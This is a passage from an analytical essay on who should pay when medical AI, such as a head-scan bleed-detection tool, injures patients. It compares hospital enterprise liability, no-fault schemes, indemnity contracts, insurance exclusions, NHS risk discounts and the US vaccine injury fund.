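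Price and Cohen's *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2023) proposes making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that occur within them. The head-scan patient would still have to show that someone was careless, but it would matter much less whether that person was the radiologist, an outside contractor or whoever configured the alerts. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026) proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, regardless of fault. If a careful radiologist and a well-tested tool both missed a faint bleed, the patient would be compensated under Logue's rule but not under Price and Cohen's, which requires negligence.

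### What a hospital answers for already

Until the middle of the twentieth century, US courts treated hospitals as charities and gave them immunity when their salaried doctors were negligent. Sundholm's *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech* dates the decline of that immunity from a 1942 decision in Washington, D.C. For a while afterwards, hospitals were liable for administrative errors but not medical ones. For example, giving blood to the wrong patient counted as administrative, while giving the wrong blood to the right patient counted as medical. Courts eventually abandoned the distinction because too many cases were hard to classify.

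In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Mello and Guha report that the plaintiffs could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software managed administrative functions. A hospital that keeps using an old version of a head-scan tool could face a similar argument.

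A hospital is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, but the hospital may be liable for their negligence too if it presented them to patients as its own. It can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing a product, though courts have not settled how much checking it must do. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a patient sued over jaw implants made by Vitek. A New Mexico appeals court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for an implant the doctor had selected. It left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implant, but said such a duty would be unwise if hospitals only repeated the FDA's work with far fewer patients to study.

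That reasoning is weaker for AI, because a hospital that tests a tool on its own patients may learn something the FDA never knew. Current law may also give the hospital little reason to test. In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello suggested that a poor, opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, since lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque one caused the injury. She also thought that keeping a human in the loop may increase a hospital's risk of liability, because a patient can connect the error to how a person used the tool.

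Some invented figures show how review can protect patients but cost the hospital money. Without a reviewer, the tool misses ten bleeds a year and only one of the ten injured patients can prove a case, so the hospital pays for one injury. With a reviewer, six patients are injured, but half of them can point to a reviewer's mistake, so the hospital pays for three. At $500,000 per injury, review prevents four injuries but raises the hospital's damages from $0.5 million to $1.5 million. Under a no-fault rule, the hospital would pay for all ten injuries without review and all six with it, so review would save it $2 million before staff costs. Price and Cohen's rule falls between the two, since patients would still need evidence of negligence.

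### A tool that is accurate in one hospital and not in another

Price and Cohen look to hospitals mainly because of contextual bias, the tendency of a medical AI system's accuracy to vary from place to place. Price's *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* traces part of the problem to training data, much of which comes from leading hospitals with experienced staff and good records. A tool trained on their patients' data may do worse on a rural hospital's patients, and the rural hospital may not have a specialist free to follow up each flag.

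*Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) collects evidence that buyers can learn little from public sources about how well a medical AI device will perform. Of the 903 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024, fewer than a third came with results broken down by sex, and fewer than a quarter with results by age. Accuracy can also drift when nobody has altered the system. Systems for predicting sepsis became much less accurate in 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic changed who was in hospital. Most problems reported to the FDA were technical, but those involving human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm a patient.

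The FDA's reports would rarely reveal that one hospital's tool had become less accurate. Five devices accounted for 98% of the AI reports between 2010 and 2023, and most reports described the error only as a "malfunction". The hospital is better placed to notice, but Price points out that insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring. Without that payment, richer hospitals may have no reason to monitor their tools. Liability could give them one, but poorer hospitals would still lack the money.

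A hospital that expected to pay for these injuries would test the tool on its own scans before relying on it. Suppose the developer reports that the tool catches 90% of bleeds, but on this hospital's scanners it catches only 70%. The hospital runs it on 50 old scans with confirmed bleeds and investigates if it misses ten or more. This test would reveal the problem about 96% of the time, and raise a false alarm about 2% of the time if the tool did catch 90%. A small hospital might have only ten such scans. If it investigated after three misses, it would notice the problem only 62% of the time, so it would do better to pool its scans with similar hospitals.

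The hospital would also check for drift. It sees too few bleeds in a month to measure the miss rate reliably, but it can track how often the tool flags a scan and how often radiologists disagree with it. Suppose a scanner upgrade causes six extra missed bleeds a year, and this happens about once every five years. Monthly checks find the problem in two months instead of 12, which prevents five injuries each time, or one a year on average. If the checks cost $100,000 a year and each injury costs $500,000, the checks are worth doing. But the hospital saves money only if it would otherwise have to pay for more than one in five of those injuries.

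Finding drift is of little use if nobody can act on it. Someone on duty needs the authority to switch the tool off without waiting for the developer or the manager who bought it. The hospital also needs enough radiologists to read the scans unaided while the tool is off. A hospital that has cut its staff because the tool saves time may feel it has to leave a faulty tool running. Enterprise liability should discourage such cuts, because the hospital would pay for the injuries as well as save on salaries.

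Some of this work depends on the developer. A hospital can't plan a sensible test if it doesn't know which scanners the training images came from, or check an update it hasn't heard about. Price and Cohen therefore make hospital liability conditional on hospitals having the information they need to adapt and monitor the tool, and argue that liability should shift to the developer if it keeps that information secret. Developers would then have good reason to share test results and announce updates.

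Sundholm doubts that information is enough, because hospitals often lack the expertise to analyse it. A developer might also hand over thousands of pages of technical documents and argue that liability now rests with the hospital. Results for each make of scanner, and software that lets the hospital run its own tests, would be more useful.

Doctors have objected to enterprise liability for a different reason. The Clinton administration's 1993 health reform task force included a version of it in its proposals, and doctors' groups fought it because they expected hospitals to micromanage them and drop those who seemed risky. One of their representatives complained of losing a "constitutional right to be sued". They were probably right that hospitals would interfere more. A hospital that paid for missed bleeds might require every radiologist to lock in a first reading before seeing the AI's result.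 Whether this rule is micromanagement or good practice depends on whether it prevents injuries.

### Making the hospital, the developer and the doctor liable together

Chan (2022), in *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems*, would instead treat physicians, manufacturers and hospitals as a common enterprise and hold them strictly liable, without asking which of them failed. The idea builds on David Vladeck's proposal for driverless cars, under which an injured person could collect the full amount from any member of the enterprise when nobody can tell who was at fault. The member that paid could then seek contributions from the others.

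Chan expects this to give everyone involved a strong incentive to take care. The economic model gives some reason for doubt, because no split of a single loss gave both the hospital and the developer enough incentive to take their precautions. If the doctor also bore a share, the hospital and the developer would have even less at stake.

Sundholm accepts joint liability but would limit it to cases in which the tool falls below its own standard. In his example, an AI tool detects eye disease 90% of the time, compared with 70% for competent clinicians. After its fifth update, it misses a case that all four earlier versions would have caught but a competent clinician would have missed. Sundholm would hold the developer, the hospital and the clinicians liable, even though the tool is still more accurate than a competent clinician.

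Under this rule, developers and hospitals would want to keep every old version and run it on new scans to find errors introduced by an update. But an update that catches more bleeds overall will often miss a few that the old version caught. If each of those misses led to liability, a developer might withhold an update that would help patients. Sundholm suggests that average performance could set the standard. This would reduce the problem, but a single missed scan would then be very weak evidence that the tool fell below the standard. A developer could also avoid raising the standard by not improving its tool, though Sundholm replies that competitors would overtake such a developer.

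He also wants courts to require the parties to split the loss proportionally, so that a powerful hospital could not push most of it onto doctors or small developers. A panel of experts might advise on the shares, though he concedes that this would be extremely difficult, for the same reasons that fault is hard to determine.

The table applies each proposal to a patient injured by a missed bleed.

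| What happened | Price and Cohen | Chan | Sundholm | Logue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital carelessly failed to test the tool on its scanners | Hospital | Hospital, developer and doctor | All three, if the tool did worse than its own standard | Developer and hospital |
| The developer kept poor results for those scanners secret | Developer | Hospital, developer and doctor | All three, if the tool did worse than its own standard | Developer and hospital |
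| Everyone was careful, but an update made the tool worse | Nobody | Hospital, developer and doctor | All three | Developer and hospital |
| Everyone was careful, and no version would have caught the bleed | Nobody | Hospital, developer and doctor | Nobody | Developer and hospital |

### Logue's statute and the cost of insuring people twice

Logue would adopt no-fault enterprise liability only where three conditions hold:

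1. The AI enterprise is the cheapest cost avoider among the parties that liability can influence.
2. Consumers will not respond to the risk themselves. They misjudge it, and their health and disability insurers don't charge more to people who use risky AI products. Hanson and Logue (1990), in *First-Party Insurance Externality*, had already used this point about premiums to argue for enterprise liability.
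3. The remaining injuries strike individuals separately, so an enterprise can insure against them and include the cost in its price.

Logue thinks physical injuries from cars, robots and medical AI meet these conditions. Financial advice fails the third condition because a market crash hurts all of an adviser's clients at once, so Logue would leave AI advisers under existing duties of care and loyalty. Some medical AI may have a similar problem. A faulty update to a head-scan tool could reach hundreds of hospitals on the same day, and an insurer that covered them all would face many claims together.

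Logue sketches a federal statute modelled on workers' compensation. Injured people would claim through an administrative agency, which would award fixed benefits for financial losses and for harms such as pain. They could no longer bring state tort claims for injuries the statute covered.

The design incentives depend on how the statute treats injuries that involve no AI. Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss 16 bleeds a year on their own and 10 with the AI tool. Without the tool, four of the 16 patients prove negligence and the hospital pays them $500,000 each, or $2 million in total. With it, all 10 patients collect a fixed benefit of $300,000, and the hospital and developer owe $3 million between them. The tool prevents six injuries but raises the total bill by $1 million. The hospital might stop using the tool unless benefits were lower or the statute also covered injuries that involve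 no AI.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that even if strict liability makes AI safer, it would greatly increase the number of injuries insured twice. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover for the injury. When a business also insures itself against having to compensate them, its customers pay for the second policy through higher prices.

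Suppose almost nobody can prove negligence when the head-scan tool fails, and the expected harm is $60 a scan. Suppose also that strict liability would lower the harm to $50. Every $2 that liability insurance pays out costs another $1 in legal fees, administration and profit, so patients would save $10 in harm but pay $25 in overheads on $50 of compensation that mostly duplicates their own cover. If strict liability instead halved the harm to $30, they would save $30 and pay $15 in overheads. The argument therefore depends on how much safer strict liability would make the tool, which nobody has measured.

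Both sides of the calculation can be disputed. Health insurance pays for treatment but usually not for lost earnings or years of care at home, so someone with brain damage may have much less insurance than Geistfeld's argument requires. An agency with fixed benefits should also cost less to run than the courts. Logue and Geistfeld both start from the fact that patients rely on their own insurance, but Logue uses it to explain why patients won't demand safer products, while Geistfeld uses it to argue that making companies insure them as well is wasteful. Sie objects on principle in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, arguing that strict enterprise liability stretches tort law beyond its proper bounds.

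### How a contract moves the loss

A hospital that compensates a patient may be able to recover the money from the developer, depending on the licence. Mello and Guha advised hospitals in 2024 to bargain hard because many developers were competing for their business and their data. They suggested an indemnity under which the developer pays for errors in the model's output and the hospital pays for misuse or poor deployment. They also wanted licences to set minimum levels of insurance and require developers to tell hospitals how they validated the model.

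Licences often contain terms that work the other way. A developer may disclaim responsibility for clinical decisions, as HeartWise in effect did when it left the final decision to the clinic. It may also cap what it will pay. Suppose a hospital pays $150,000 a year for its licence, and the developer covers model errors up to one year's fees. If the model causes two injuries costing $500,000 each, the developer pays $150,000 and the hospital pays $850,000. The developer bears 15% of the loss, far below the 53% share that would have led it to pay for retraining in the earlier example. The injured patients receive the same amount with or without the cap, so they have no reason to object to it, even though it makes further injuries more likely.

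An indemnity for model errors is also worth little if the hospital can't show that the model was at fault. EisnerAmper, a consultancy, warned in July 2026 that organisations have trouble reconstructing which technology they used, what it produced and what the clinicians could see. If only the developer keeps logs, it has a large advantage in a dispute over fault. Mello advises hospitals to record the exact version of each model and the software it runs in. A careful hospital would also keep its own copy of each scan, the threshold in use at the time, the tool's output and the time the radiologist saw it. It would also require the developer to give notice before any update.

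Sundholm is less confident than Mello and Guha that bargaining will produce fair terms. Even with good records, an opaque model may leave it unclear whether poor training, careless use or the hospital's own procedures caused an error. Large hospital groups could force small developers to accept too much of the risk, and a developer with a product in high demand could do the same to a small hospital. The buyer's market that Mello and Guha described may also have changed since 2024.

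### Policies that exclude AI

Whoever bears the loss will usually want insurance for it. The three standard exclusions that took effect in January 2026 apply to generative AI. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives their definition, which covers models trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". Software that drafts a radiology report plainly fits. A tool that only marks a scan as abnormal might not, although an insurer could argue that a flag is a response. Until a court decides, a hospital worried about its cover has a reason to prefer the tool that only marks scans.

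These exclusions apply to general liability policies. Hospitals normally insure malpractice separately, so the exclusions may affect developers more. Jergler describes an exclusion from the insurer Berkley that could affect them more still. It removes cover for almost any use or development of AI from several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which software companies commonly buy in case their product fails a customer. It even applies when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

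A developer with such an exclusion can still sign a generous indemnity but may be unable to honour it. A hospital could miss this if it asks only how much insurance the developer carries, so it also needs to read the policy's exclusions.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that many older policies may cover AI because they don't mention it. She expects exclusions to spread quickly, but thinks some insurers will see an opportunity and cover AI risks for an extra charge. These insurers could also influence how hospitals use AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how companies might adopt safer practices to earn lower premiums, and how those practices could then become industry standards. An insurer could, for example, offer a discount to hospitals that test each tool locally and check it every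 month.

### Premium discounts in the National Health Service

England's National Health Service (NHS) offered hospitals discounts of this kind for more than a decade. Under NHS indemnity, which began in 1990, the health service took over liability for negligence by its hospital doctors. *The Impact of Risk Management* calls this an enterprise liability system. Patients still had to prove negligence, so the system was closer to Price and Cohen's proposal than to Logue's.

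*Medical Negligence and the NHS* (1999) suggests that moving liability to the organisation may at first have weakened the incentive to prevent injuries. From 1991 individual hospital trusts were liable for new incidents, but a trust whose services were in steady demand could pass the cost on to the public bodies that bought those services. In 1995 a national scheme began pooling the trusts' costs, which protected each trust from a single ruinous claim but also meant that other trusts paid for some of its mistakes.

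The scheme therefore gave trusts a discount on their contributions for meeting safety standards, and auditors checked whether they met them. The discount was 10% for the first level, 20% for the second and 30% for the third. A trust with a £5 million contribution would have saved another £1 million a year by moving from the first level to the third.

*The Impact of Risk Management Standards on Patient Safety* (Fenn, Gray and colleagues, 2013) compared the standards hospitals reached between 2001 and 2008 with their rates of MRSA, an infection that resists many antibiotics. Infections fell at some hospitals as their standards rose. Good management could explain both, so the researchers tested whether the standards themselves reduced infections. For the higher levels of the standards, the data were consistent with this, though such a test cannot rule out every other explanation. HealthManagement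 (2008) describes earlier work on the same question that adjusted for each hospital's patient numbers, bed occupancy and case complexity.

The evidence from maternity care is less encouraging. Obstetrics and gynaecology's share of claims fell from 28% in 1995–96 to 16% in 2005–06, but *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* found no evidence that the standards had directly affected the number, severity or type of claims. The share could have fallen because claims in other specialties grew.

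None of these studies isolates the effect of liability. They examine a discount for passing an audit, and NHS indemnity covered every trust, so there were no English NHS hospitals under a different rule to compare against. The government also set a target in 2004 to halve MRSA bloodstream infections, which gave hospitals another reason to reduce them. The MRSA result makes it plausible that hospitals will adopt specific safety practices when an insurer pays them to, but it doesn't show whether they would have found those practices themselves if they had simply been liable for the injuries.

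The NHS abandoned the audits after a series of reports on poor care. HFMA's *CNST to improve link to claims* reports that the last assessments were due in March 2014 and that the scheme would focus more on outcomes. An insurer covering hospital AI would also have to choose between rewarding good procedures and basing premiums on claims. Discounts for local testing might reward hospitals that keep good paperwork and ignore the test results. Premiums based on claims are harder to lower with paperwork, but a patient may bring a claim over a missed bleed years after the hospital has replaced the tool.

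## When a fund pays without proof of fault

Hospitals in the NHS scheme paid only when a patient proved negligence. A no-fault fund drops that requirement and usually protects the companies involved from lawsuits in return. Both of the main proposals for an AI injury fund copy the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in the United States, which has taken claims since 1988. Its history shows how injured people fare under such a fund and gives some evidence on whether makers keep improving a product when they no longer pay for the injuries it causes.

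### Why Congress created the vaccine fund

The DTP vaccine protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). In the 1970s and 1980s many parents blamed it for seizures and brain damage. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011) describes how product liability suits against DTP makers rose from nine in total between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, and how two of the three US makers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and the country ran short of the vaccine when Lederle had production problems in 1984.

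The DTP vaccine probably did not cause many of the worst injuries blamed on it. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 people with brain disease that doctors had attributed to pertussis vaccination. Eleven had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. DTP often caused fever and sometimes brief seizures, but the lawsuits were pressing makers to fix a much more serious defect that may hardly have existed.

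### How a claim works

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. In outline:

1. The injured person files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims, usually within three years of the first symptom. The opposing party is the health secretary, not the maker.
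2. The government reviews the medical records and decides whether to concede, settle or contest the claim.
3. If the two sides do not settle, one of eight special masters, who hear only vaccine cases, decides whether to award compensation and how much.
4. A successful claimant receives medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is $250,000.
5. The claimant accepts the result, or rejects it and sues the maker.

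The Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which symptoms must start. A severe allergic reaction must start within four hours of vaccination, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, must start three to 42 days after a flu vaccine. If an injury and its timing match the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Someone whose injury is not on the table can still claim, but must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it.

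A tax on vaccines pays for the programme, which the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) runs. The rate is 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents (HRSA, 2025), so a measles, mumps and rubella dose carries a tax of $2.25, whoever makes it.

In exchange, makers gained strong protection. Nobody can sue a maker for more than $1,000 without first going through the programme. A claimant who then rejects the award can still sue over a badly made batch. But a maker that followed federal rules is generally safe from claims about missing warnings, and from punitive damages unless it committed fraud or similar wrongdoing.

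### Slower and more adversarial than planned

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) reports that by 1 August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 petitions and compensated almost exactly half. It had paid out about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees. For vaccines distributed from 2006 to 2024, HRSA puts the rate at about one person compensated per million doses, but its own figures of 11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses give a rate of nearly two.

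The half of petitions that failed includes more than 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism. Special masters rejected the test cases in 2009 and 2010, and the programme dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in the next two fiscal years. About 74% of the petitions filed since 2006 that have reached a decision succeeded.

The Act required special masters to decide cases within 240 days. Cases now take two to three years on average, and in 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found an average of five and a half years for claims filed since 1999. Engstrom, in *A dose of reality for specialized courts*, studied nearly three decades of the programme's records and concluded that its simpler procedures had largely failed to make decisions faster or more consistent. Both sides still acted as opponents, and she attributes the failure partly to some causation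 questions being hard under any procedure and partly to disputes over which injuries the programme should cover.

*No-fault vaccine insurance* (1999) found inconsistent outcomes across 786 contested claims from the programme's first eight years. A claimant's chances depended partly on which special master heard the case and which lawyer and experts appeared. In pertussis cases, the programme often compensated injuries that scientists did not recognise as effects of the vaccine.

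Lawyers have also taken a growing share of the money. In 1990 the fund paid them less than three cents for every dollar it paid claimants. In fiscal year 2025 it paid claimants $143 million and lawyers $64 million, or 45 cents per dollar. That is close to the 50 cents assumed in the earlier example of Geistfeld's objection to strict liability, and it excludes the cost of the government's own lawyers and the special masters. The lawyers' share has grown partly because awards have become smaller. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, reports that 94% of recent petitions involved adults. Many of those petitions concern shoulder injuries from badly placed injections, which bring far lower awards than injuries that leave a child needing lifelong care.

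Still, a claimant with a modest injury can find a lawyer more easily in the programme than the head-scan patient could in court, because the fund pays lawyers for reasonable claims that fail.

### The COVID-19 scheme

Compensation can be hard to get even when claimants don't have to prove fault. People injured by COVID-19 vaccines, for example, must use a separate scheme for public health emergencies, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which has much stricter rules.

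| | Vaccine programme | COVID-19 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Usually three years from the first symptom | Usually one year from the dose |
| Proof | The table's presumption, or more likely than not | "Compelling" medical and scientific evidence, with no table for COVID-19 vaccines as of April 2025 |
| Who decides | A special master, with appeals to the courts | Health officials, with no appeal to a court |
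| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Lawyers' fees | The fund pays | The claimant pays |
| Share of decisions in the claimant's favour | 50% | 1.5% |

HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows 7,407 decisions on COVID-19 claims by 1 June 2026. Officials found 109 claims eligible and had paid 60 of them. About three quarters of the refusals were for a missed deadline or missing medical records, so officials never ruled on causation in those cases.

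A one-year deadline could be just as harmful in an AI scheme. A patient may not know that software read his scan, let alone that it missed something, unless the hospital has to tell him.

### The programme in 2026

The vaccine programme's coverage depends on federal policy, which has become unstable. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending six vaccines for all children. A federal court suspended the change in March, and the government appealed. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) explains that if the new schedule took effect, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., might try to remove some of those vaccines from the injury table. It is unclear whether he has that power. If he did remove them, people injured by those vaccines could sue the makers directly, and the makers would still have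 to pay the tax until Congress repealed it.

Lawyers for claimants are pressing for a larger injury table. American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* describes a petition to extend it to more than 300 conditions, which would give many more claimants the presumption of causation. In October, Kennedy began a wider effort to document health problems reported after vaccination, including a clinic and payments to doctors who report suspected injuries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

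A table that officials can revise lets a fund keep up with science. It also lets a government change who gets paid and which companies are protected, for reasons unrelated to science. An AI developer deciding whether to rely on such a fund would have to consider how long the protection was likely to last.

### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*

Hannah Bruesewitz had a DTP vaccination in April 1992, when she was six months old, and began having seizures within 24 hours. She had more than 100 in the next month and has lasting disabilities. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, a month after the government had removed her seizure disorder from the injury table for DTP. They lost because they could not prove causation without the table's presumption, although the programme paid $126,800 towards their legal costs. They then sued Wyeth, which had bought the vaccine's maker, Lederle, arguing that a safer design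 had been possible.

The case depended on how to read one sentence of the Act, which protects makers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 for Wyeth. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that a different design can always avoid a side effect, so the word "unavoidable" has a purpose only if courts take the existing design as given. The sentence also mentions manufacture and warnings, two of the three usual kinds of product defect, but not design.

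Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, read the sentence as protecting a maker only if no feasible alternative would have removed the side effect without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. Scalia objected that nobody could say how much extra cost or lost effectiveness was too much. Courts face the same difficulty whenever a patient proposes a safer design for an AI tool, but they usually consider the proposal anyway.

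The justices also disagreed about who would improve vaccines if juries could not judge their design. The majority pointed to the Act, which requires federal agencies to promote safer vaccines. Sotomayor replied that the FDA licenses a vaccine that is safe and effective without asking whether a safer one is possible. She thought competition would not fill this "regulatory vacuum", because vaccines have few makers and a largely guaranteed market.

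Later events give her argument some support. The Act created a federal task force on safer childhood vaccines, but the government disbanded it in 1998 and did not revive it until August 2025. An agency may lose interest in a design problem that an injured patient's lawyer would usually keep pursuing.

### Did vaccines become safer anyway?

The DTP vaccine is the obvious test. The old version contained whole killed pertussis bacteria, while the newer acellular vaccines contain only a few purified proteins and cause fewer fevers and seizures. Japan adopted acellular vaccines in 1981. The FDA licensed one for older children in December 1991 and for infants in 1996, and Wyeth stopped making the whole-cell vaccine in 1998.

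American makers therefore completed the switch after they gained their protection. They had other reasons to switch. Parents and doctors wanted a vaccine with milder side effects, the US government sponsored large trials in Europe, and successful makers could expect an official recommendation to bring them a market. The earlier lawsuits may also have prompted some of the work, so the timing does not show that liability was unnecessary. Infants in the US got the new vaccine 15 years later than children in Japan. That delay is consistent with Sotomayor's worry, but regulators also had reasonable doubts about how well the new vaccines worked.

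Those doubts proved partly right. Nicola Klein and colleagues found in 2012 that a child's odds of catching whooping cough rose by about 42% each year after the fifth dose of the acellular vaccine. The newer vaccine is gentler, but its protection fades sooner. A jury looking at one injured child would see the case for the gentler vaccine but not the protection lost by switching to it. Similarly, a jury looking at one missed bleed would see the case for a lower alert threshold but not the false alarms it would cause.

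In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), the economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that made certain vaccines more profitable: a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, Medicare coverage of flu vaccines, and the 1986 protection from lawsuits. New clinical trials for the affected diseases rose about two and a half times, but she found no comparable rise in earlier-stage research. Companies seem to have pursued existing ideas once they were worth developing. Her main estimate combines the three policies, so it does not isolate the effect of the lawsuit protection, and a count of trials cannot show whether the new vaccines were safer. Still, the results suggest that such protection can bring companies back to a market that liability has driven them from, much as implant patenting recovered after Congress exempted suppliers.

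Makers can also lose a great deal without paying damages. In 1999 doctors' reports to a national database linked RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine, to a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants. The CDC told doctors to stop using it, and the maker withdrew it about a year after its launch. Merck then tested its own rotavirus vaccine on about 70,000 infants, a trial large enough to detect a similar risk. The threat of losing the whole market clearly affected design, but that threat depended on someone collecting the doctors' reports.

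The fund can also weaken the incentives of whoever gives the injection, because it protects them too. A shoulder injury, for example, comes from placing the needle too high. In January 2021 the health department tried to remove this injury from the table, arguing that poor technique caused it, not the vaccine. The next administration reversed the decision within months. Vaccine makers, who cannot control how the needle is placed, still pay the tax that finances these awards, and a pharmacy whose staff inject carelessly pays nothing towards them.

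### Why a flat tax does little for safety

A maker that halves the injuries its vaccine causes still pays a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. The tax does not rise and fall with total payouts either. In September 2024 the fund held $4.6 billion, enough to cover more than 20 years of claims at the 2025 rate.

From 1988 to 1997 the rates partly reflected risk. The tax was $4.56 on a DTP dose and six cents on a dose without the pertussis part. But the law applied the DTP rate to acellular vaccines too, so a maker saved no tax by switching to the gentler design.

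The alternative is experience rating, in which an organisation's premium depends on its own injury record. Suppose a fund covers ten developers of head-scan tools. Each tool reads 100,000 scans a year and injures ten patients, and the fund pays each patient $500,000. The fund therefore pays out $50 million a year, or $50 a scan. One developer could retrain its model for $800,000 a year and prevent six injuries.

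| How the fund charges | Retraining cuts this developer's payments by | Does it retrain? |
|---|---|---|
| The same tax on every scan | $0.3m | No |
| Half flat tax, half own record | $1.65m | Yes |
| Entirely own record | $3.0m | Yes |

Under the flat tax, retraining saves the fund $3 million, but nine tenths of the saving goes to the developer's competitors. Retraining pays for itself for the developer once injuries caused by its own system determine about 19% of its premium, rather than all of it.

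Small developers are harder to rate. A developer that averages one injury a year has a 37% chance of having none in a given year and a 26% chance of having two or more, purely by luck. The fund could average several years, but by then the developer may have replaced the model. Unlike a flat tax, experience rating also gives companies a reason to contest claims and conceal injuries.

### Evidence from workplaces and roads

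Workers' compensation is the largest test of experience rating, which ties an employer's insurance premium to its own claims. Injured employees in the US receive benefits without proving fault and generally cannot sue their employer. Employers buy insurance to cover these benefits. Claims raise a large employer's premium but hardly change a small employer's.

In work published in 1989 and 1990, Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi compared workers' compensation benefits and death rates across jobs and states. They estimated that deaths at work would be between a fifth and a third higher if employers did not bear the cost of these benefits. The estimate extrapolates to a world with no workers' compensation, which nobody has observed, and it does not compare workers' compensation with lawsuits.

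Claims for lesser injuries often rise with benefits, probably because workers report more injuries or return to work later. John Ruser found in 1985 that this increase was smaller in larger firms, whose premiums follow their own records more closely. This supports the idea that tying premiums to a firm's record matters, although large firms may also be better at disputing claims.

The original move from lawsuits to workers' compensation had mixed results. Price Fishback found it was associated with more deaths in coal mining. Miners worked out of sight of their supervisors and controlled many of the precautions themselves, so employers may have been the wrong party to charge. A fund that charged only developers would have the same weakness where hospitals control the order of review.

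Under no-fault car insurance, a driver's own insurer pays for his injuries, and he can sue the other driver only if the injuries are serious enough. Careless drivers therefore pay for less of the harm they do to others. Elisabeth Landes estimated in 1982 that no-fault insurance raised road deaths, by more than 10% in states with the tightest limits on suing. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) also found an increase of about 10%, but David Loughran's 2001 study for the RAND Corporation found no effect.

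The studies disagree partly because states that adopted no-fault insurance differed from the others, and their roads and cars were changing at the same time. Drivers have a strong reason to be careful no matter who pays, because they could die in a crash. A developer faces no such danger, so its level of care could fall more than a driver's when a fund takes over its liability.

### Who would pay for an AI fund?

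Sie proposes a no-fault programme for medical AI injuries, modelled on the vaccine programme. He thinks tort law exists to let people hold wrongdoers accountable, so a patient whom nobody has wronged should not have a tort claim. That patient may still need money, however. He also wants to avoid deterring companies and doctors from using AI that helps patients.

Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes public funding for a narrower group: people injured during regulatory sandboxes, in which a government lets companies test products under relaxed rules. Utah's prescription pilot is one example. Tran argues that a state that designs and supervises an experiment helps create its risks and should help pay for them. The fund would also spare victims from having to explain an opaque system, protect small companies from ruin, and make the public more willing to trust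 the experiment. Tran leaves open how the state and the companies would share the cost, and whether victims could still sue.

The comparison with vaccines favours Tran's version. *Comparing No-Fault Compensation Systems for Vaccine Injury* (Fairgrieve, Borghetti and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of compensating vaccine injuries to Germany between the wars, where disputes over compulsory smallpox vaccination led an official committee to recommend it. In 1953 a West German court held that people injured by compulsory vaccination were entitled to compensation, based on a much older principle that the state should compensate sacrifices for the common good. A patient in a public experiment also takes a risk that produces knowledge for others, whereas a stroke patient whose hospital uses an established tool takes a risk mainly for his own benefit, as with any other treatment.

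A fund's effect on workflow design depends on who pays for it. If taxpayers paid every claim and nobody could sue, neither the hospital nor the developer would have a financial reason to take precautions, as under the first rule in the economic model, where nobody is liable. The fund would compensate patients for injuries that the second read and retraining could have prevented.

A tax on each scan would make hospitals consider whether a scan was worth the risk, but it would not reward a better tool, as premiums based on injuries could. Alternatively, the fund could pay patients promptly and then recover the money from a negligent hospital or developer, much as British motor insurers can after a crash in an automated car. That would bring back arguments about fault, but they would be between organisations with lawyers and records, after the patient had been paid.

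### What counts as an AI injury?

Most people are healthy when they receive a vaccine, and the date of the injection is known. A stroke patient may suffer permanent brain damage even if everyone reads the scan correctly. The vaccine programme covers significant worsening of an existing condition, and a fund could do the same, but it would still have to separate the harm caused by missing the bleed from the harm caused by the stroke itself.

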